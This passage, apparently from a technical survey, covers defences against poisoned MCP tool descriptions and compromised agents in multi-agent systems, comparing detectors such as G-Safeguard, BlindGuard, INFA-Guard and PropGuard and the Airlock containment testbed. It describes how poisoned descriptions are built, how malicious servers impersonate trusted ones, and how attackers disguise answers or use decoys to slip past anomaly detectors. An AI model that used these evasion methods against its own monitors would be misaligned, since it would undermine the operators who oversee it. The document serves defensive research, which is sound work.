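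Shapley values can reveal both patterns, but computing them takes many runs. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes a method that applies them to events in an agent's run. A first step that takes fewer runs is to remove all the tools from one server together, since the server's owner controls all their descriptions and 20 tools may come from only five or six servers. Two poisoned tools on different servers could still mask each other.

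### Disconnecting the tool from old conversations

Once the operator has identified the server, removing it from the host's configuration takes its tools off the list, but the history of earlier conversations may still contain them. If one of those conversations is reopened, the model can request a removed tool. Li and Gao found that none of their four hosts checked whether a requested tool still existed before trying to call it. The call failed, but the error message could then lead the model to choose a wrong tool.

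The history may also still contain the injection, for example in an old reply from the tool. The operator should save the conversations as evidence and have users start new ones. Users lose the context they had built up, and any unfinished work needs checking before they copy it into a new conversation.

### Approved lists

An approved list limits the agent to servers that somebody has checked. Microsoft recommends keeping one list for the whole organisation and switching off the option that allows all of a server's tools, so that the agent gets only the tools it needs.

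The list keeps out unknown servers and lookalikes. On npm, a large public registry of JavaScript packages, Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in additions such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of these groups, the packages had different maintainers. These packages aren't necessarily malicious, but their similar names make it easy to install the wrong one.

An approved list doesn't help when an approved server turns malicious, as in Microsoft's example. A link on the list may also end up pointing to someone else's code. Li and Gao found 516 registry listings that pointed to GitHub account names their owners had deleted or given up. Anyone could register those names and publish a replacement server at the old address. The main drawback of a list is delay, because staff can't use a new tool until somebody has reviewed it.

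A scanner can help with the review, but its threshold needs care. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a scanner that flagged 367 of 491 samples from MCPTox, or 74.7%. The scanner rated 92.3% of the samples as low risk and the rest as medium. One use the paper suggests is automatically blocking servers with critical risk, but that setting would have blocked none of the samples. The paper doesn't report how often the scanner flags harmless descriptions.

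### Pinned versions and description hashes

A company can pin a tool server by specifying an exact version, so that new releases don't install automatically. This works for a server that runs on the company's own machines, but the owner of a remote server can change it at any time without the company installing anything. *MCPGuard* (2025) notes that MCP implementations don't require versions to be signed or changes to be audited, which makes such changes hard for users to detect.

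A description hash also covers remote servers. When the company approves a tool, the host computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the tool's name, description and parameters. It recomputes the hash whenever it fetches the tool list, and withholds the tool if the hash has changed. The hash has to include the parameters because they have their own descriptions, and *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* assumes an attacker can write in those too.

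In Microsoft's example, a hash check would have withheld the checking tool as soon as its description changed. But a hash check can't detect poison that was already in the approved description, or a change in what the server does with the data it receives. It also doesn't cover replies, so Li and Gao's false error message would pass. Whenever the tool's owner makes an innocent edit, even a spelling correction, the company can't use the tool until somebody has checked the change. Pinning versions also delays security fixes.

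### Signed definitions

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. The provider signs each tool definition with a private key, and the host checks the signature with the matching public key. Every change to the definition requires a new version number and a new signature. The host stores a hash of the approved definition and asks the user to approve the tool again if the version is newer or the content has changed under the same version number.

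The signature stops impostors, because an attacker can't sign as a trusted firm without its key. Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" mainly for this kind of impersonation, so their claim to prevent it doesn't mean they prevent hidden instructions in a tool's description. In Microsoft's example, the developer who pushes the update might well have the firm's key. The signature would then be valid, and only the request for fresh approval could stop the attack.

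The definition can also include a hash of the server's interface, which would reveal a change in the calls the server accepts. But a server can start copying its data to an attacker without changing its interface. Bhatt and colleagues require a new version for any change in function, but a dishonest provider can ignore that rule.

If hosts use a central identity service to check tools, that service can revoke a bad tool's credentials, which could cut the tool off from many companies at once. The proposal lets each host decide whether to accept older versions of a tool. An operator can return to the last good version only if the host accepts older versions, but an attacker could use the same permission to bring back a version with a known flaw.

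Bhatt and colleagues list slower calls, key management and extra work for providers among the drawbacks. Companies would also lose access to unsigned tools if they enforced the scheme strictly. The proposal comes with demonstration code but no measurements of how well the scheme works or how much it slows an agent.

### Re-approval when a description changes

Hashes and signatures can detect a change, but a person still has to decide whether it is harmless. Microsoft recommends reviewing a new tool description as carefully as a change to the agent's own system prompt. In MCPTox, the effective poisoned descriptions had three parts: a condition ("before any file operation"), an action that involves another tool, and a plausible reason. When Wang and colleagues used older injection texts that contained only the action, almost none worked. A description that contains instructions about other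 tools therefore deserves suspicion, even if the stated reason sounds sensible.

The reviewer needs to see the raw text of each description. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists descriptions that contain invisible characters or letters that look like other letters. Some hosts show only a server's name and status, which isn't enough for a review. A program that displays the old and new descriptions side by side and marks unusual characters would make review much easier.

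The tool has to stay off during the review, or the new description will influence the model before anyone has approved it. The manufacturer might go a morning without automatic bank checks as a result. If requests for approval come too often, people may start accepting them without reading. Asking one trained person to approve changes for the whole company would reduce that risk, though each review might take longer.

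### Separate credentials and sandboxes

Giving each tool its own credential limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential and lets the operator revoke one tool's access without affecting the others. Huang and colleagues recommend sandboxing tool servers by running them in containers, giving them read-only access to only the folders they need, and limiting their network connections. A malicious checker confined this way couldn't read the payment files itself.

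Its tool description could still instruct the model to read them, because the container confines only the server's code and the description enters the same list as every other tool's. Neither measure would stop the MCPTox attacks, in which legitimate tools do the harm with their own valid credentials.

Stopping them requires limits on what the model can do after it has read the description. The manufacturer could give the bank-detail checker to a separate agent that has no mail tool and no access to invoices. That agent would receive a supplier's name and account number and could return only "match", "no match" or "unknown". A poisoned description could still produce a false "match", but it couldn't collect invoices or redirect email. The drawback is that the assistant could no longer ask the checker a follow-up question or pass on an explanation.

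Microsoft suggests less drastic limits, such as scanning the parameters of outgoing calls for sensitive data and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. The scan might have caught the invoice summary in Microsoft's example, but it would be less likely to catch a changed account number, which looks like any other. Human approval works only if the person sees the details. Most of the hosts that Li and Gao tested hid a call's parameters by default, so the user saw that an email had been sent but not who received it.

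### Delayed updates and quarantine by a registry

A company can also wait a set period, such as a week, before it accepts a new version. If the version is malicious, somebody else may discover it in the meantime. The delay doesn't protect against an attack aimed at one company, or one that nobody notices within the week. It also doesn't apply to remote servers, which change without the company's consent. Urgent security fixes arrive late unless staff can make exceptions, and an attacker may try to pass off a malicious update as an urgent fix.

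Registries can act for all their users at once. Administrators of PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, can quarantine a suspect project, which makes it unavailable for installation while they investigate. They can restore it if it turns out to be harmless. Quarantine stops new installations, but copies already installed keep running. A false alarm interrupts installation for everyone who depends on the project.

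Quarantine by a registry would be weaker for many MCP servers. Four of the six registries that Li and Gao studied mainly list links, and over 99% of the servers in those four have their code on GitHub. Removing a listing would hide the server from new users, but its code would stay online and already connected hosts would stay connected. The registries also seem slow to update their listings, as they still included 1,379 servers whose links no longer worked. An operator who sees a tool disappear from a registry should disconnect it locally and find out why it was removed.

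## Simulated agent networks that find and cut off a compromised agent

A bad tool or document can do damage through an agent that reads it and passes the content on. In the upstream version of the Norvale attack, the research agent reads a planted page and passes account 7731 to the purchasing assistant in its summary. Several research teams have built detectors that try to identify the compromised agent from the messages between agents. They test these detectors on simulated networks where they plant the attacks themselves.

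### Agents as nodes and messages as edges

The researchers model a system as a graph. Each agent is a node, and an edge from agent A to agent B means that B reads what A writes. The edges form a chain, a tree, a star with one agent at the centre, or a random pattern. In a typical experiment, eight agents answer the same question separately, then read their neighbours' answers and answer again, for three rounds. The majority answer becomes the system's answer.

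The researchers compromise some of the agents, often three of eight, in one of three ways. In a prompt attack, they instruct an agent to argue for a wrong answer to a question from a standard test such as CSQA (common sense), MMLU (exam subjects), or GSM8K and MATH (mathematics). The papers call this prompt injection, although the agent gets the bad instructions directly rather than through a document. In a tool attack, they expose an agent to malicious tool content from the InjecAgent test set. In a memory attack, they put false records in an agent's memory, and the agent passes on conclusions drawn from them.

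The attack success rate in these studies is the share of agents whose output is wrong or harmful. It seems to exclude the planted attackers, since it can be as low as 3% before the agents have read each other's answers. Because ordinary mistakes count, even a perfect defence would not bring the rate to zero on hard questions.

### G-Safeguard, which learns from labelled attacks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, check the whole network at the end of each round:

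1. A text-embedding model turns each agent's answers, and the messages along each edge, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. A graph neural network combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents it reads from, and gives a probability p that the agent is compromised.
3. The system removes every outgoing edge of the flagged agents, so nobody reads their messages in the next round.

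The network learns from simulated conversations in which each agent has a label y, with 1 for compromised and 0 for honest. Training minimises the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For a compromised agent, this loss is about 0.11 if the network gives p = 0.9 and about 2.30 if it gives p = 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. The researchers need labelled examples of attacks to calculate it, and a company is unlikely to have these for an attack it has never seen.

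The table shows the attack success rate in chains of GPT-4o-mini agents.

| Attack | Before agents read each other | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, CSQA | 29.1% | 45.9% | 27.5% |
| Prompt, MMLU | 19.6% | 34.5% | 22.0% |
| Prompt, GSM8K | 11.3% | 15.2% | 9.6% |
| Tool | 3.1% | 36.5% | 3.0% |
| Memory | 8.8% | 18.1% | 10.0% |

On CSQA, the agents got 29.1% of answers wrong before any attacker could reach them (first column). The rate with G-Safeguard was 27.5%, so it prevented nearly all of the spread.

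G-Safeguard did not reduce tool attacks for every model. Attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku agents succeeded more often with it than without it in all four kinds of network. In chains, for example, the success rate rose from 20.8% to 29.2%. For DeepSeek-V3 agents in chains, the rate was 42.7% with or without G-Safeguard. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues trained the detector only on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, although it did reduce prompt attacks on CSQA and MMLU for every model they tested.

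Wang and colleagues also applied G-Safeguard's detector, trained on eight-agent systems, to larger systems without retraining it. After three rounds, the attack success rate fell from 25.9% to zero with 20 agents, from 50.8% to 11.5% with 65, and from 22.8% to 2.2% with 80. They acknowledge that G-Safeguard can't prevent the first compromise. By the time it flags an agent, others may already have adopted the false claim.

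### BlindGuard, which learns only from clean runs

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, avoid the need for labelled attacks by training on normal conversations. They represent each agent by its own answer, the average of its neighbours' answers, and the average of all answers. To create artificial anomalies, they pick some agents at random and add noise to the numbers x that represent their answers:

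x̃ = x + α‖x‖ · ε/‖ε‖

Here ε is a random direction, ‖x‖ is the length of x, and α sets how far the altered answer moves. Training then pulls the representations of normal agents together and pushes the altered ones away. In use, an agent's anomaly score is

s(i) = −(1/N) Σ sim(z_i, z_j)

where z_i is the trained representation of agent i and the sum covers all N agents. An agent whose answer resembles few of the others gets a high score.

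BlindGuard flags the three agents with the highest scores and removes edges. Miao and colleagues call this "bidirectional edge pruning" and write that it cuts edges both to and from the flagged agents. Their formula for the edges that remain is narrower:

E⁺ = { e_ij : agent i is not flagged }

In the next step of the method, agent j reads the answer of agent i along edge e_ij, so i is the sender. The condition applies only to senders, so an edge from an honest agent to a flagged one stays. The paper's pseudocode contains the same condition. For two-way isolation, the condition would also have to require that agent j is not flagged.

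Letting a silenced agent keep reading messages makes little difference in an experiment that counts wrong answers, because the agent can't mislead the others. In a company, it could leak data. If an attacker controlled a research agent and the operator blocked only its outgoing messages to other agents, it could still read a purchasing assistant's messages and send their contents out through a web tool. The final vote may be another gap, since the pseudocode combines the answers of all agents, apparently including the flagged ones.

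BlindGuard was usually less accurate than G-Safeguard when G-Safeguard had trained on the same kind of attack. In chains of GPT-4o-mini agents with no defence, CSQA prompt attacks succeeded on 42% of agents, compared with 24% with BlindGuard and 19% with G-Safeguard. For tool attacks, the rates were 48%, 16% and 10%. The gap was larger with a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, whose agents had CSQA rates of 75%, 46% and 21% in random networks.

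G-Safeguard fell behind BlindGuard on a type of attack it had not been trained on. Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on prompt attacks, then tested both detectors on memory attacks. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen compromised agent above a randomly chosen honest one, which is 50% for random guessing. BlindGuard reached 73% to 79%, while G-Safeguard reached 60% to 64%, down from 94% to 96% when it was trained on memory attacks. Attacks succeeded less often with BlindGuard than with G-Safeguard in chain, tree and star networks, and equally often in random networks.

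### How many agents to flag

Miao and colleagues set BlindGuard to flag three agents because they had compromised exactly three. An operator doesn't know how many agents are compromised, and when there is no attack, the same setting would cut off three uncompromised agents, more than a third of an eight-agent system.

They also tried flagging every agent above a fixed score, which worked about as well in chains and trees. But the success rate of memory attacks rose from 9% to 15% in random networks and from 9% to 16% in stars. Both rates are still lower than without a defence. The results don't include how many honest agents the fixed score would silence in clean runs.

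*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) also works without attack labels. The system compresses the record of several rounds, then tries to reconstruct it. It gives a high anomaly score to any agent whose answers or connections it reconstructs badly, and removes the highest-scoring agent from later rounds. The method covers invented facts as well as attacks, so the removed agent may be mistaken rather than malicious. The difference matters to an operator after the removal, because a mistaken agent may need only a better source, while a hijacked one needs investigation.

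A company could instead choose the threshold from its own clean runs. *SKYNET* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for whole tasks, setting the threshold so that only a chosen share of clean training runs exceeds it. The paper reports a false positive rate below 1%. At 1%, a company with 10,000 clean runs a month would get 100 false alarms. SKYNET flags the task, not the agent, so staff would still have to find the source of each alarm.

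### INFA-Guard and the agents an attacker has misled

Cutting off the original attacker may come too late if other agents have already started repeating its claim. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls these agents infected. An infected agent is not under the attacker's direct control and gives a sound answer at first, but later gives the attacker's answer.

They let attackers spread a claim for one round, then compared a defence against attackers alone with a defence against both attackers and infected agents. When infected agents were left untreated, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks. In the Norvale case, if the assistant has already absorbed the summary, it will probably keep repeating account 7731 even after an operator isolates the research agent.

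INFA-Guard estimates two probabilities for each agent, one that it is an attacker and one that it is infected. An infected agent must have received the claim from somebody, so a lone infected agent among healthy neighbours is implausible. The training loss includes a penalty for such predictions:

P_inf(i) × (1 − highest P_atk among neighbours)² × (1 − highest P_inf among neighbours)²

If an agent has a 0.8 probability of infection and no neighbour exceeds 0.1 on either measure, the penalty is 0.8 × 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.52. If one neighbour has a 0.9 probability of being the attacker, the penalty falls to about 0.006. The same rule helps the system find an attacker it would otherwise miss, because the system checks the neighbours of agents that have changed their answers.

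INFA-Guard uses a language model to remove the malicious content from infected agents' replies, and those agents continue working. It replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker, with the same model, role, memory and tools. This works when all the agents answer the same question. In the purchasing system, the replacement for the research agent might be a second payment agent, which can't summarise the trade press and has a bank credential it shouldn't have.

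### PropGuard, which repairs the source and replays the rest

PropGuard, whose scorer can mistake misled agents for attackers, goes back through a record of the agents' interactions to correct the point where the poison entered. Yan and colleagues structure this record as a graph with a separate node for each agent in each round. Edges connect an agent to itself in the next round and a sender to the agents that use its message. Each node stores the agent's answer, the messages it received, its memory and its tool results.

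1. A small graph network, trained partly on labelled attacks, reads only the answers and gives each node a risk score. The three nodes with the highest scores become starting points.
2. A language model called the inspector explores from each starting point. It sees the nearby nodes with their full records, adds one connected node at a time to a suspicious group, and decides when to stop.
3. A second model examines each node in the combined group. It decides whether the node is harmful and, if so, whether the harm came from a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself.
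4. The system keeps the harmful nodes and the links between them. Any harmful node with no other harmful node leading into it counts as a source.
5. It repairs each source, for example by suppressing an instruction, cleaning a memory, or producing a tool result or answer again.
6. It reruns every step that a repaired source could have affected, in the original order.

Suppose the research agent's 10:15 summary led to the assistant's draft, which led to the payment agent's plan to pay account 7731. The search might start from the payment plan and work back to the summary. If the second model marks all three as harmful, the summary counts as the source, because nothing harmful leads into it. If the model wrongly clears the summary, the draft counts as the source by the same rule. The assistant would then rewrite the draft from the same poisoned summary and could easily name account 7731 again.

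Yan and colleagues trained the inspector, a Qwen3.5-4B model, by letting it try several searches of the same graph. The reward was higher when the group it chose matched the true path of the attack, and each extra node reduced the reward slightly. Training took about ten hours on eight data-centre GPUs. It seems worthwhile, because the success rate of tool attacks in random networks rose from 7.3% to 18.7% when the researchers replaced the inspector with a rule that always adds the riskiest neighbour.

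In one example with eight GPT-4o-mini agents, three attackers argued for the wrong definition of a logical fallacy. The five honest agents began with the right answer, but the attackers persuaded all of them. PropGuard traced the error to three starting points, all of them attackers in the first round. After it regenerated their answers and reran the later discussion, the system returned the right answer.

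### Results in chains

Yan and colleagues report two measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is again the share of agents that the attack compromises, and the multi-agent system defence success rate (MDSR) is the share of tasks in which the system as a whole withstands the attack. Suppose three attackers and five honest agents vote, and two of the honest agents switch sides. ASR is 2/5, or 40%, but the attackers' side wins the vote five to three, so the task counts as a failure for MDSR.

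Each cell below gives ASR, then MDSR, in per cent, for chains of GPT-4o-mini agents after three rounds. AgentSafe, the only method here that doesn't analyse the graph, checks permissions on messages and restricts access to memory.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | AgentSafe | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, CSQA | 52.0 / 46.7 | 26.7 / 75.0 | 52.3 / 51.7 | 16.0 / 75.0 |
| Prompt, MMLU | 40.7 / 60.0 | 16.7 / 83.3 | 39.7 / 68.3 | 12.3 / 90.0 |
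| Prompt, MATH | 24.7 / 75.0 | 23.0 / 78.3 | 26.0 / 76.7 | 8.0 / 91.7 |
| Tool | 44.0 / 58.3 | 26.7 / 80.0 | 10.0 / 96.7 | 6.3 / 95.0 |
| Memory | 29.3 / 75.0 | 11.3 / 88.3 | 31.7 / 68.3 | 6.7 / 93.3 |

PropGuard has the lowest ASR in every row, but it doesn't always save the most tasks. On CSQA, PropGuard and G-Safeguard both save 75.0% of tasks, even though fewer of PropGuard's agents end up wrong. Correcting one more agent helps only if it changes the result of the vote. Against tool attacks, AgentSafe saves 96.7% of tasks and PropGuard 95.0%.

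That last difference is probably one task. Every MDSR figure in the comparison is a multiple of one-sixtieth, which suggests 60 tasks per setting, so AgentSafe would have saved 58 and PropGuard 57. It matters more that AgentSafe did little against prompt attacks and saved fewer tasks than no defence under memory attacks, because an operator who doesn't know how the poison entered could not rely on it.

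### Cutting edges or repairing the source

Removing edges is simple and fast. In Miao and colleagues' test, three rounds took 0.53 minutes per task without BlindGuard and 0.56 minutes with it. PropGuard, which has to search the graph, diagnose the nodes and rerun part of the task, ran slower than the lighter graph-based defences.

Cutting an agent's outgoing edges also discards its correct output. If the research agent reports one false bank account and nine correct facts about suppliers, the assistant loses all ten. The loss can be larger in a chain, where everything from upstream agents has to pass through that agent's outgoing edge. The simulations probably understate this loss, because an agent in a debate can answer the question alone, while the payment agent can't do its job without the draft.

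Yan and colleagues tested the choice more directly by keeping PropGuard's detection the same and changing only what happened after it. The table shows the percentage of tasks saved in random networks.

| Attack | Repair and replay | Edge removal instead of repair | Repair without the diagnosis step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, CSQA | 83.3 | 76.7 | 75.0 |
| Tool | 96.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Memory | 93.3 | 85.0 | 88.3 |

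If each cell covers 60 tasks, repair saved 164 of 180 tasks and edge removal saved 149. Without the diagnosis step, repair saved 150, so nearly all of its advantage depended on a correct diagnosis. This is moderate evidence for repair. It comes from the team that designed the method, and from tasks where rerunning a step has no outside effects. Rerunning a step that sends an email or pays a supplier could repeat the email or payment.

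Like a model that builds a provenance graph, the diagnosing model reads the injection and may be misled by it. In these experiments it was GPT-4o-mini, the same model the attacked agents used. If it wrongly clears a source, that source continues to supply the rest of the system. Edge removal requires only that the compromised agent has a high score, not that anyone understands the attack.

A false alarm does less harm under repair than under edge removal. In the memory case where PropGuard wrongly included one harmless agent among the sources, that agent only had to produce its answer again. Edge removal would have silenced it for the rest of the task.

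The operator can combine isolation and diagnosis. They could reasonably start by cutting the suspect agent's edges in both directions and keeping its records, then attempt the diagnosis while the payment agent is idle. If the diagnosis identifies a bad memory or tool reply, the operator can repair it and reconnect the agent. If it doesn't, the agent stays disconnected, and the operator knows what the system has lost.

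### The same defence gives different results in different papers

The four main papers all tested G-Safeguard against InjecAgent tool attacks in random networks of GPT-4o-mini agents. The attack success rates they report after three rounds differ widely.

| Tested by | No defence | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (G-Safeguard) | 26.2% | 3.3% |
| Miao and colleagues (BlindGuard) | 39.8% | 5.1% |
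| Zhou and colleagues (INFA-Guard) | 67.5% | 13.1% |
| Yan and colleagues (PropGuard) | 48.3% | 25.3% |

The rates without a defence range from 26% to 68%, so the experiments can't be equally hard, even though they share a dataset, a model and a type of network. INFA-Guard's rate is also 2.1% in its own paper but 17.7% in PropGuard's. These gaps don't imply that anyone ran a test unfairly, since small differences in the wording of the attack, the choice of cases or the training data could explain them. But percentages from different papers can't be compared. G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard also both had their lowest rates in tests their own teams set up.

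### Attackers who try to avoid the detector

An attacker who knows about BlindGuard can try to make a false answer resemble an honest one. Miao and colleagues tested a simple version of this attack on CSQA by giving the compromised agents the correct answer and telling them to imitate its reasoning while arguing for the wrong one. BlindGuard's AUC was 76% to 84%, and the attack succeeded on 21% to 28% of agents after three rounds, compared with 22% to 30% for the ordinary prompt attack.

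The disguise gave the attacker no clear benefit, but the comparison doesn't include the disguised attack without a defence, so the disguise may simply have made the attack less persuasive. The disguise was also fixed in advance, while a determined attacker could try many versions, keep the ones with low anomaly scores, and adjust after each failure.

In another test, one compromised agent drew attention by writing something unrelated to the question while its partners argued more subtly. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 36% of agents in star networks and 31% in random networks. BlindGuard reduced these rates to 17% and 18%, and G-Safeguard reduced both to 20%. However, BlindGuard could flag three agents, so the decoy used up only one of its three flags. A decoy might work better against a system such as GUARDIAN, which removes one agent at a time.

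To test PropGuard on unfamiliar network layouts, Yan and colleagues trained the inspector only on random networks and then used it unchanged on chains, trees and stars. The CSQA attack success rate was 16% in chains, 18% in trees and 21% in stars, close to the 18% in random networks. This suggests that the search method carries over to new layouts, but the agents, tasks and types of attack stayed the same, and the layouts did not change while the agents were working.

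### How the simulated systems differ from a company's

BlindGuard's anomaly score depends on most agents being sound. If six of eight agents already repeat the false account, the two that still give the old one differ most from the average. BlindGuard reduces this problem by running after the agents' first answers, before the false account has spread. An operator who first runs it after a complaint could cut off the agents that were right.

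The agents in these experiments also do nearly the same job, so disagreement among them is a useful warning. In the purchasing system, a press summary, a payment draft and a bank instruction differ even when no agent is compromised. Wang and colleagues came closer to such a system by giving agents different roles in a framework called CAMEL. G-Safeguard identified attackers there with over 80% accuracy, although the agents were still answering test questions.

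*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph closer to a company's system, with both agents and tools as nodes and tool calls as edges. A language model monitors the graph and can raise an alert or intervene. He and colleagues demonstrate it on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose agent system. Two case studies can't establish an error rate. They also assume that the monitoring model is uncompromised, although it reads the same messages as the agents.

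The planted attackers may be easier to notice than the research agent would be. In a prompt attack, an agent argues for the wrong answer because it was instructed to mislead the others. The research agent, which isn't trying to mislead anyone, reports one false sentence in an otherwise accurate summary, in its usual style. A detector that turns the whole summary into one list of numbers might barely register the change.

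Experimenters also have the advantage of labels. G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard learn from labels that identify the attackers, and PropGuard's inspector learns from the true path of each simulated attack. Even BlindGuard needs runs known to be clean. A company whose supplier collection has contained a planted page for months could unknowingly train BlindGuard on poisoned conversations, and the detector would then treat the false account as normal.

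Finding the right agent also doesn't identify the page that misled it, and a replacement agent would read the same page. PropGuard comes closest to what the operator needs, because its diagnosis separates poisoned messages, tools and memories. To find the page, the operator would still need the research agent's record of what it read before 10:15. The operator could then test those texts with a method such as AttnTrace.

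## A running testbed that measures what isolation costs

The agents in the simulated networks answer test questions, so a defence can silence one of them with little loss. Measuring the effect of isolation on a working system requires cutting off parts of it while it runs, then counting both the harm and the useful work that remains. The most direct measurement of this so far comes from Airlock, a containment system that Zhan and colleagues describe in a preprint of November 2026. They tested it on a small network of computers with real smart-home devices attached.

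### A smart-home service with a bad schedule

In the main example, users send a household assistant a request about every two seconds, and about 30% of the requests operate a desk lamp. A planner agent supplies a device schedule once, at the start, and the assistant reads it into a memory that all its later turns share. A third agent, which handles automation, switches two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule.

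The researchers put a wrong entry in the schedule. Everything the assistant does after reading it is tainted, while the automation agent stays clean. Device commands are protected, meaning that tainted work must never trigger them, but answers to users are not. An alert identifies the schedule as faulty either before the assistant has read it (early) or 15 seconds after the assistant starts serving users (late).

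By the late alert in a typical run, 15 of the 81 tasks were tainted and 7 tainted lamp commands had gone through. Another 13 commands were still preventable, and the first was due 7.6 seconds later. Across the larger workflows that Zhan and colleagues tested, agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable actions when the alert arrived. Clearing only the queue of pending actions would prevent almost nothing, because the tainted agents would go on to produce new ones.

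### How Airlock finds the affected work

Airlock runs on EdgeCitadel, the same group's software for starting agents and carrying messages between them. Each site has a background program, called a site daemon, that starts tasks, delivers messages and carries out device commands. The agents don't hold the device credentials, so the daemon can refuse a command.

When one agent hands a task to another, the permissions can only narrow:

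Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(child agent) ∩ Scope(parent)

Grant is everything the administrator allows that agent to do, and Scope is what it may do in the current task. Suppose the administrator lets the research agent browse the web and send mail, but the purchasing assistant's current task allows only browsing. If the assistant starts a research task, the research agent can browse but not send mail. This limits what a hijacked research agent can do, but the agent can still put a false account number in its summary, because it is allowed to write summaries.

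Airlock needs a provenance record to follow the false number. Each daemon logs what every task reads and writes, and a central controller joins the logs into a graph. The graph's links represent data passing between tasks, consecutive turns that share a memory, and delegation from parent to child. The controller starts at the source named in the alert and follows the data and memory links forwards to find all the tainted work. If the alert contains only a bad result, the controller first traces backwards to list possible causes.

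It can then use six switches at each site. Three are temporary and pause a task, hold everything it sends, or hold a single message or scheduled action. The other three are permanent and withdraw a task's permission, block its access at the receiving end, or cancel a credential.

### Full quarantine and the minimum-cost cut

Airlock's default response is full quarantine. The controller pauses every tainted task, revokes its permission to send anything, and holds every tainted file and pending action. In the smart home, this stops the assistant completely but leaves the automation agent running.

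The alternative, the optimised cut, blocks only enough to keep taint from reaching protected actions. In the smart home, the assistant loses permission to operate the lamp but can still answer questions.

The controller finds the cut on a graph of the work now in progress. A start point s connects to all the tainted tasks, an end point t stands for all the protected actions, and the edges between them are messages and actions that could happen next. Each available action a, such as pausing a task, has a cost c(a) and removes a set of edges R(a). The controller picks the set of actions C that solves

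minimise Σ c(a) over all a in C, so that no path leads from s to t once the removed edges are gone

An action helps only if it arrives in time. If d(e) is the earliest moment at which edge e could cause its effect, the controller counts an edge as removed only if

now + β + L(a) < d(e)

L(a) is the expected delay at the site that has to carry out the action, normally 0.4 seconds, and β is a planning allowance of 0.05 seconds.

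The following example uses the purchasing system and invented costs. The assistant is tainted, and the protected actions are payments and outgoing mail.

| Action | What it blocks | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the assistant | Its drafts, its mail and its answers to staff | 8 | 0.4 s |
| Hold the assistant's drafts | Its drafts to the payment agent | 3 | 0.4 s |
| Withdraw the assistant's mail permission | Its mail | 2 | 0.4 s |
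| Pause the payment agent | All payments | 10 | 0.2 s |
| Stop the mail server | All outgoing mail | 4 | 0.2 s |

Holding the drafts isn't enough on its own because it leaves the mail route open. Holding the drafts and withdrawing the mail permission closes both routes for a total of 3 + 2 = 5, compared with 8 for pausing the assistant, and the assistant can still answer staff questions.

If an email containing account 7731 will leave in 0.4 seconds, withdrawing the mail permission would take too long (0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45 seconds), as would pausing the assistant. Stopping the mail server takes 0.25 seconds. The least disruptive cut that works is now to hold the drafts and stop the mail server, for a total of 3 + 4 = 7, which prevents everyone in the company from sending mail for a while.

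This problem is hard in general, because one action can block several unrelated routes and the controller has to find the least disruptive combination that blocks every route. But most of Airlock's switches are nested, so pausing a task, for example, blocks everything that withdrawing one of its permissions would block. Zhan and colleagues prove that a standard maximum-flow calculation gives the exact answer when the switches are nested, and it took about 0.03 milliseconds. The controller uses slower exact methods for other cases.

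The result depends on accurate cost estimates. Airlock bases these mainly on the healthy work that an action would interrupt at that moment, so it assigns almost no cost to withdrawing a permission from a briefly idle agent, even if the agent has important work an hour later. Across 172 runs, the correlation between the estimated cost and the work actually lost was only 0.13. It rose to 0.7 in a later check that also counted the work each agent was expected to do.

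Agents keep working while the controller decides, so tainted messages could get through before every site has acted. Airlock therefore starts with more holds than the cut requires. Each site confirms its part and reports how far its log had reached at that moment. Once the controller has read all the logs up to those points and found no open route, it recalculates the cut and releases the unnecessary holds. Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted task can carry out a protected action after this confirmation, provided that the alert identified the true source and every action passes through a daemon. In the main workflow tests, confirmation came a median of 0.18 seconds after the alert.

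### What each response stopped in the smart home

The table compares the responses using averages over five runs. "Rejecting the source" means blocking the planner's output. "Cutting the agent's edges" means removing a flagged agent's outgoing links, as Wang and colleagues do in G-Safeguard.

| Response | Tainted lamp commands, early alert | Tainted lamp commands, late alert | Correct answers, early alert | Automation commands, early / late alert |
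|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 13 | 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Reject the source | 0 | 13 | 45 | 13 / 10 |
| Cut the agent's edges | 17 | 11 | 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Stop the agent's team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Block all device actions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 9 | 13 / 10 |
| Optimised cut | 0 | 0 | 9 | 13 / 10 |

After the late alert, no response produced any correct answers, so the automation commands are the only healthy work to compare. Blocking all device actions lost all of those commands. Stopping the team and full quarantine had identical results because both stopped the assistant and left the automation agent running. In this service, a fixed rule about teams worked as well as tracing.

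The optimised cut kept the assistant running after the late alert, but the assistant gave an average of 32.6 tainted answers per run. Whether keeping it running is an advantage depends on what people do with the answers. Unless the manufacturer also classes answers about bank details as protected, the assistant could go on giving clerks account 7731.

### Why rejecting the source works early and fails late

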